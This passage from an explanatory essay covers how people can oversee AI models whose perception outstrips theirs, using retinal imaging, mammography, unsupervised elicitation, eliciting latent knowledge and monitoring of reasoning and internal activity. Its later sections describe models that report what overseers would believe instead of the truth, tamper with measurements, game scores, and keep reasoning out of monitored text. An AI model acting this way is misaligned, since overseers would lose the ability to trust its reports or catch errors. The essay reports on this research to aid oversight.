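3. Heat maps don't show what about an area matters, so they also altered photographs step by step to make the network more confident that an eye was male or female. The "male" versions gained thick vessels and a dark ring around the optic disc.
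4. They turned these impressions into 14 measurements and compared men and women on 100 new photographs. Nine measurements differed.
5. They tested those nine on another 400 photographs, this time correcting for the number of tests. Five differences held up.

Men's retinas were darker around the optic disc than women's. Their blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and nodes (points where branches meet or end), and covered more of one quarter of the retina. Delavari and colleagues made the heat maps and altered photographs with a simpler network than their best one because its pictures were easier to interpret, so they may have missed features that only the better network used.

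All five differences are small. Their size, $d$, is the gap between the male and female averages divided by the spread within each sex, and it ranges from 0.19 to 0.30. If a feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, someone who measured it perfectly would pick the male eye out of a pair with probability

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best single feature, the number of nodes, gives 58%. Independent features combine as $d=\sqrt{d_1^2+d_2^2+\dots}$, which for all five is 0.55 and gives 65%.

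Delavari's team then taught people the features. The Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health, where the project's leader works, reports that the accuracy of 26 ophthalmologists and 31 non-experts rose from about 50% to about 66%. The five features could provide almost exactly this accuracy if they were independent. But four of them describe the same network of vessels and must overlap, so people may also have learned other cues.

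An earlier attempt by Dieck and colleagues had less success. Their online quiz taught people to use the angle between two veins and gave them 50 practice photographs with feedback. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54%, while the network scored 82.9%. The participants judged one photograph at a time, which is harder than choosing between two.

So researchers have narrowed this acuity gap but not closed it. An ophthalmologist who is right on 66% of pairs could serve as a weak supervisor, but is still a much worse judge than the model. The search also depended on records of each patient's sex, without which Delavari's team could not have trained the network, tested the 14 measurements or scored the people they taught. Researchers can therefore use the method to explain a reading they have already verified, but they need records to verify it first.

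Teaching experts to see a feature also requires that people can describe it. Gichoya's team covered parts of X-rays, filtered the images and made heat maps, but found no region or pattern that accounted for the AI's predictions of race, so they had nothing to teach radiologists to look for.

Pointing works better when experts can see a feature but often miss it. Early diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, shows up as tiny swellings in blood vessels that even experienced ophthalmologists overlook. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a network that scores small patches of a photograph separately and averages the scores. The highest-scoring patches therefore contribute directly to the network's answer, whereas a heat map is made after the answer. On 65 photographs that ophthalmologists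 had marked by hand, 96% of the regions the network highlighted contained a real sign of disease.

Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the study, then graded photographs without AI, with the network's verdict, and with the verdict plus up to 12 boxes around suspicious patches. Djoumessi and colleagues report that the boxes improved accuracy on mild disease by 17.5% and made grading about 25% faster. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the network was wrong on a quarter of them, so the ophthalmologists could not simply trust it. The study is small, but the results are what one would expect when judges can see a feature once someone points to it.

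### What happens when experts check the model's advice?

Hospitals often make an expert responsible for the final decision, but this protects patients only if the expert can recognize bad advice. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters had actually written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

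| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with bad suggestions. If these rates held across the last 40 mammograms, the very experienced group got about 71% right overall and the inexperienced group about 62%. Accepting every suggestion without looking would have got 70% right, so the very experienced group improved on the suggestions by only about one percentage point, and the inexperienced group made the results worse.

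These numbers don't apply directly to clinics, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than a real system's would be and nobody's health depended on the ratings. The effect may also not be specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

A model can also mislead readers when it flags nothing. In an eye-tracking study of ten British screening readers, also in Sánchez's review, median sensitivity on cancers the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The readers apparently took the lack of a warning to mean there was no cancer.

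A test with a real AI system gave a more mixed result. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists assessed 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI support, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it, so sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. But they raised fewer false alarms, so specificity rose from 67% to 86%, and total correct decisions rose from 562 to 610. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman.

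One remedy, which Sánchez recommends, is for experts to form their own view before they see the model's. This resembles how Jin and colleagues hid a model's answer from the copy that checked it. It helps when the expert can judge the feature better than chance. An ophthalmologist who hasn't been trained to identify a patient's sex does no better than a coin toss, so their view would disagree with the model's about half the time, whether the model was right or wrong.

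### Ruling out wrong answers

An expert who can't name the right answer may still recognize some wrong ones. A cardiologist might not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgements alone.

Suppose each question has $K$ possible answers, each in a different expert's field. For each question, the researchers pick one expert at random and ask whether the correct answer is in that expert's field. If the expert says yes, the researchers know the correct answer. If the expert says no, they can rule out one wrong answer, and each wrong answer is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

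A model that is right never chooses the excluded answer. A model that is wrong chooses it with probability $1/(K-1)$, because there are $K-1$ wrong answers. If the model's accuracy is $A$, it therefore avoids the excluded answer with probability

$$q=A+(1-A)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}=\frac{A+K-2}{K-1}.$$

Solving for $A$ gives the estimate

$$\hat A=(K-1)\,\hat q-(K-2),$$

where $\hat q$ is the share of questions on which the model avoided the excluded answer. With four options and a model that does so 90% of the time, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

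Exclusions carry less information than correct answers, so it takes $\bigl(1+\frac{K-2}{A}\bigr)n$ exclusions to match the precision of $n$ correct answers. That is about four times as many in the example above, but 71 times as many with 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time. Yin and colleagues ran into this problem when a model had to assign Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries. On the smaller version of the test, correct answers gave an estimate of 19.4% and exclusions gave 10.8%, with a standard deviation of more than 16 points. On medical abstracts, where the model was more accurate and there were more examples, the two estimates were much closer, at 70.4% and 68.8%.

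They also used exclusions to improve a system. A program tried different ways of organizing calls to language models and kept those that scored best on the excluded answers. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three sets of questions. The search changed how the system used its models but didn't retrain them.

No experts took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from answers they already knew, so every exclusion was correct, and all the tasks they report used text. Real experts would sometimes rule out the right answer, and the formula magnifies such mistakes. In the example with four options and a model that is 70% accurate, suppose 5% of exclusions rule out the right answer, independently of what the model chose. The model then avoids the excluded answer 87% of the time instead of 90%, and its estimated accuracy drops from 70% to 61%. If experts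 tended to make these mistakes on cases where the model could see something they couldn't, the model's best readings would lower its estimated accuracy.

Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for handling biased or uncertain exclusions, but these methods still need experts who can rule out at least one answer. If a scan might show any of several diseases, a group of specialists could often narrow the list even if none of them could make the diagnosis. The claim "This retina belongs to a woman" involves only two options, so ruling one out identifies the other. An ophthalmologist who sees no difference between men's and women's eyes can't do either.

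## Can what the model already knows replace a supervisor who cannot check?

When an ophthalmologist can't tell women's retinas from men's and has no patient files, the model itself may be the only source of information left. OmniLMM 12B improved by learning from its own judgements, which suggests that a model can hold better information than its answers show, but lists of objects and human checkers could confirm that improvement.

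Unsupervised elicitation means getting a model to apply what it already knows to a task without outside labels. It would be most useful for tasks that have no labels, but without labels it is hard to tell whether it has worked.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It starts with a pretrained language model that has had no training on human feedback, and a list of unlabeled claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems. It then searches for the set of true/false labels that the model finds most coherent, using this score:

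$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\bigl(y_i\mid x_i,\,D_{-i}\bigr)-I(D)$$

- $D$ is the set of claims $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$, and $D_{-i}$ is the same set without claim $i$.
- $P$ is the probability the model gives to a label when it has all the other claims and labels as examples.
- $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both labeled true.
- $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the balance between the two terms.

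The sum measures how well the labels predict one another. If the labels all mark whether arithmetic is correct, the model can learn the pattern from the other examples and guess a missing label. If it gives each of four labels a 90% probability, they add 4 × log 0.9, or about −0.4, to the sum. At 50% each, they add about −2.8.

If the search optimizes only for predictability, it can trivially succeed by giving every claim the same label. When Wen and colleagues left out the check for contradictions on the task of comparing chatbot replies, the search almost always did this.

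Nobody could try every combination of labels for 2,560 claims, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Label a few claims at random. Eight usually works well.
2. Pick another claim, preferably one with a logical link to a claim that already has a label. Labeled claims can come up again, which lets the search correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds likelier in view of the others.
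4. If two labels contradict each other, try every consistent way of labeling that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the changes if the total score rises. If it falls by an amount $d$, keep them with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of surviving at the first step and a 2% chance at the thousandth.
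6. Train the model on the final labels.

Wen and colleagues compared the result with training on other labels:

| Task | Benchmark labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which chatbot reply is better? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

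The benchmark labels are correct answers for three of the tasks, but for the chatbot replies each label is one person's opinion. ICM came within about a point of the correct labels on those three tasks and did better than the human opinions on the chatbot replies.

To test whether these models simply tolerate bad labels, Wen and colleagues took a set of correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models given these labels as examples did substantially worse than models given ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding better. If so, ICM can't be expected to correct a mistake that the model makes consistently, because a consistent mistake is also easy to predict.

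They also used the method on a commercial scale. A pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labeled 5,000 pairs of replies, and they used those labels to train a reward model, which they then used to train a chat assistant. They scored the assistant with another AI reward model. On average, it did as well as an assistant whose reward model had learned from Anthropic's production-grade human labels, though it was better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

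### Guessing an author's gender

The blog task is the closest of the four to reading a patient's sex from a retina. Each question pairs a blog post by a man with one by a woman, and the task is to pick the man's. The correct answers come from the bloggers' self-reported gender. Five annotators labeled 100 test pairs with 60% accuracy, while the model trained on ICM's labels was 79.7% accurate. With only 100 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way, but the gap is nearly twenty points.

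Wen and colleagues describe the model's ability here as strongly superhuman. But the five recruited annotators were not the best human experts, and someone who studies writing style for a living might do better. The annotators could read every word of both posts but couldn't infer what the words implied about the author.

Prompting the model with human-labeled examples, a conventional approach, would have wasted its ability. The annotators labeled the 48 prompt examples with only 53.8% accuracy, and a model prompted with those examples fell well short of ICM.

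ICM produced its labels without a record of the writers' gender, but Wen and colleagues needed that record to find out that the labels were good. Without it, they would have had a coherent set of answers that disagreed with people about half the time, and no way to tell whether the answers or the people were right.

The result also might not carry over to images. A language model is trained on a great deal of text whose author's gender is obvious, so it has ample opportunity to learn how writing relates to gender. A vision-language model could learn how retinas relate to sex only if its training data linked retinal photographs to patients' sex, and ICM can't supply a link that the model never learned.

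### Why ICM cannot learn to like poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They imagined somebody who loves poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one contains the word "sun". They counted that poem as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

The model could easily detect the word "sun", but it could not infer from its idea of a good poem that this reader cared about the word. ICM searches for labels that fit the model's idea. Wen and colleagues say that ICM can elicit a concept only if it is "salient" to the model. ICM may still produce labels that are highly consistent with one another, based on rhythm or imagery.

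An overseer could notice the failure on the sun poems by reading a few of the labels. If a model were asked to sort retinal photographs by sex and sorted them by something else, an ophthalmologist would see two similar-looking groups and have no reason to object.

### What happens on less convenient data?

Real tasks may lack some conveniences of these benchmarks. In February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues published *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, which tests what happens without those conveniences. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which means training a model on easy cases that people can label, in the hope that it will apply the same idea to hard ones. Their easy cases were statements about which of two numbers is larger.

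Most of their methods use a probe on the model's internal activity. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without labels. It presents each claim to the model twice, once marked true and once marked false, and looks for a direction in that activity that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. Another method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the two versions differ most.

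Canavan and colleagues tested a substitute for ICM that takes less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels as a guide. An earlier comparison had found the two methods similarly accurate. They didn't retrain any model on the labels, so ICM followed by training might do better than what they tested.

**Features more salient than truth** In one test by Canavan and colleagues, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem. When they added a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, picked at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding stray punctuation to one solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. A feature therefore seems to reduce accuracy more when it is more salient to the model.

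Another test used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. With retinal photographs, the more salient feature might be the patient's age or the type of camera.

**Unbalanced data.** Canavan and colleagues asked models to pick out malicious sequences of computer commands. When 99% or all of the training examples were harmless, only easy-to-hard generalization achieved an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger of two models, partly because it never used the unbalanced data, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. On maths solutions, however, CCS and PCA probes trained only on wrong answers did at least as well as those trained on a balanced set, though probes trained only on right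 answers did much worse. Medical screening has the same imbalance as the command data. In the Swedish mammography trial, screening or later diagnosis found cancer in fewer than 1% of the women.

**Questions without a definite answer.** An overseer also needs to know which questions a model can't settle. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, for example about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions very high truth scores, wrong ones very low scores, and opinions scores in the middle. They measured this with

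$$R=\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)},$$

where $G$ is the set of scores on maths and $X$ is an equal mixture of the maths and opinion scores. $R$ is close to 1 if all the opinions get about the same middling score, and 0.5 if the scores on opinions have the same distribution as those on maths. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 0.6, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If both kinds of question have the same average score, an $R$ of 0.6 means that the variance of the opinion scores is still two thirds that of the maths scores. A method can thus be good at the questions it can answer and give hardly any warning about the others.

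This mixture is artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, and some probes just separated maths from politics. But the setup also helped the probes, because the researchers chose which end of each direction meant "true" by checking which scored better against the correct answers. CCS and PCA find a direction without determining this, so an overseer without labels would have to decide some other way.

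### Do easy labels or many probes help?

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combines the approaches by training one probe to be consistent on the hard, unlabeled cases and correct on the easy, labeled ones. The hope is that the hard cases show which concepts the model uses there, and that the easy labels rule out concepts other than truth.

The other remedy is ensembling, which adds up the scores of 128 or 256 probes in case some detect truth and others detect something else. One version adds a probe's scores if the probe agrees with the rest of the ensemble on more than half the cases, and subtracts them otherwise. Another version, which uses both remedies, gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy cases. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on those cases counts about 55 times as much as one at 0.5.

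Both remedies sometimes helped. On the political statements, only ensembles of PCA probes tracked the facts more than the politics. But no method reliably did well on any of the three challenges, and overconfidence about opinions persisted throughout. Voting is also a weak defence against a salient distraction, since most of the probes may have detected it.

Canavan and colleagues worry most that such failures would go unnoticed. A developer might validate a method on maths problems, use it to detect something people can't see, and not learn that it doesn't work until the damage is done.

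### Reporting what the overseer would believe

The overseer's own opinion is an especially dangerous distraction. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but when asked whether it is there, the system could still give the answer that a person watching the screen would believe. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the system to report what it has worked out.

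Training on human labels can make this problem worse, because a model that reports what people would believe matches the labels even where people are wrong. Weakly supervised student models similarly copied their supervisors' consistent mistakes.

A model trained without human labels can still learn to report human opinion instead of the truth. A pretrained model has read so much human writing that it can probably predict what an ophthalmologist would say about a retina. Labels that follow the ophthalmologist's opinion would be consistent and would predict one another, just as true labels would. The professor in the maths test is a small example of an opinion competing with the truth.

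ICM's score of 90.9% on questions about common misconceptions is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that a model doesn't have to adopt what most people believe. But many people also believe and write about the correct answers to those questions. For a feature that no expert can see, the model has no such human opinions to draw on.

### When every sensor says yes

Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues turned a version of this problem into an early test in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Their text data sets use several measurements as a stand-in for the truth. For example, several sensors in a vault could each report whether the diamond is in place. If the sensors disagree, that is already a warning. The hard cases are when they all report success, because either the diamond is there or someone has tampered with every sensor.

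The model learns to predict the sensor measurements, and the researchers have some trusted examples without tampering. The task is to separate real successes from faked ones, using what the model must have learned to predict the measurements so well. The best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the data sets but did not reach the highest possible performance.

Later work found that a model's internal activity can contain the right answer even when its output is wrong. Alex Mallen and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2024), trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers could often recover the correct answer. The best probing method closed 89% of the gap between prompts with and without Bob, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. Training these probes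 still required correct answers to some easier questions.

In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire reports that models show a clear internal signal when they game a score instead of doing the task, and that probes detect it. This is encouraging because a faked score is much like a faked sensor reading. But a model that misreads a retina by honest mistake isn't cheating, so it may show no such signal.

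### Can an overseer follow the written reasoning?

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This can help with an inference gap. If a model places a street scene in a particular country, its reasoning might mention the half-hidden utility pole and then the countries that use such poles, so the overseer can check each step. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in this kind of monitoring but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

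By December 2026, that warning looked justified. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. According to the accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

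*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives figures from the report. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told.

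OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the trend will continue. Better pretraining lets models work out more without writing their reasoning down, and reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI calls measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

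As a model does more of its work outside the text, the overseer has to infer more. In the street scene example, the overseer might see only the name of a country, or a tidy explanation that leaves out the step that mattered. AISI still finds monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour requires long reasoning, and other methods can't yet fully replace it.

Written reasoning probably never helped as much with an acuity gap. A person who recognizes a friend's face can't list the steps, and a model may similarly detect a pattern in a retinal image before it writes a word. It could then write "the vessels suggest a woman" without giving an ophthalmologist anything to check.

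### Can an overseer read the model's internal activity?

The alternative is to look inside the model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work and towards safety work with nearer benefits. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor internal activity. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

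Translating internal activity into text is one of the more promising approaches. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. One turns a snapshot of the original model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training requires no human labels. It rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the snapshot.

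The descriptions revealed user traits, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the conversation. They also showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even understandable, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to corroborate their case studies. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, though the tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

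Better tools for reading a model's internal activity could help an overseer notice when the model's report differs from what it has computed, as when it labels a retina as a man's but its internal activity represents a woman. Such tools might also narrow some inference gaps. Schut and colleagues, for example, extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, who can test a new idea by using it in games.

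If the model's internal activity and its answer both indicate "woman", the overseer can conclude only that the answer is honest. The two would also match in a model that had learned to base its answer on the camera rather than the eye, so the ophthalmologist would still need the patient's file to check the answer.
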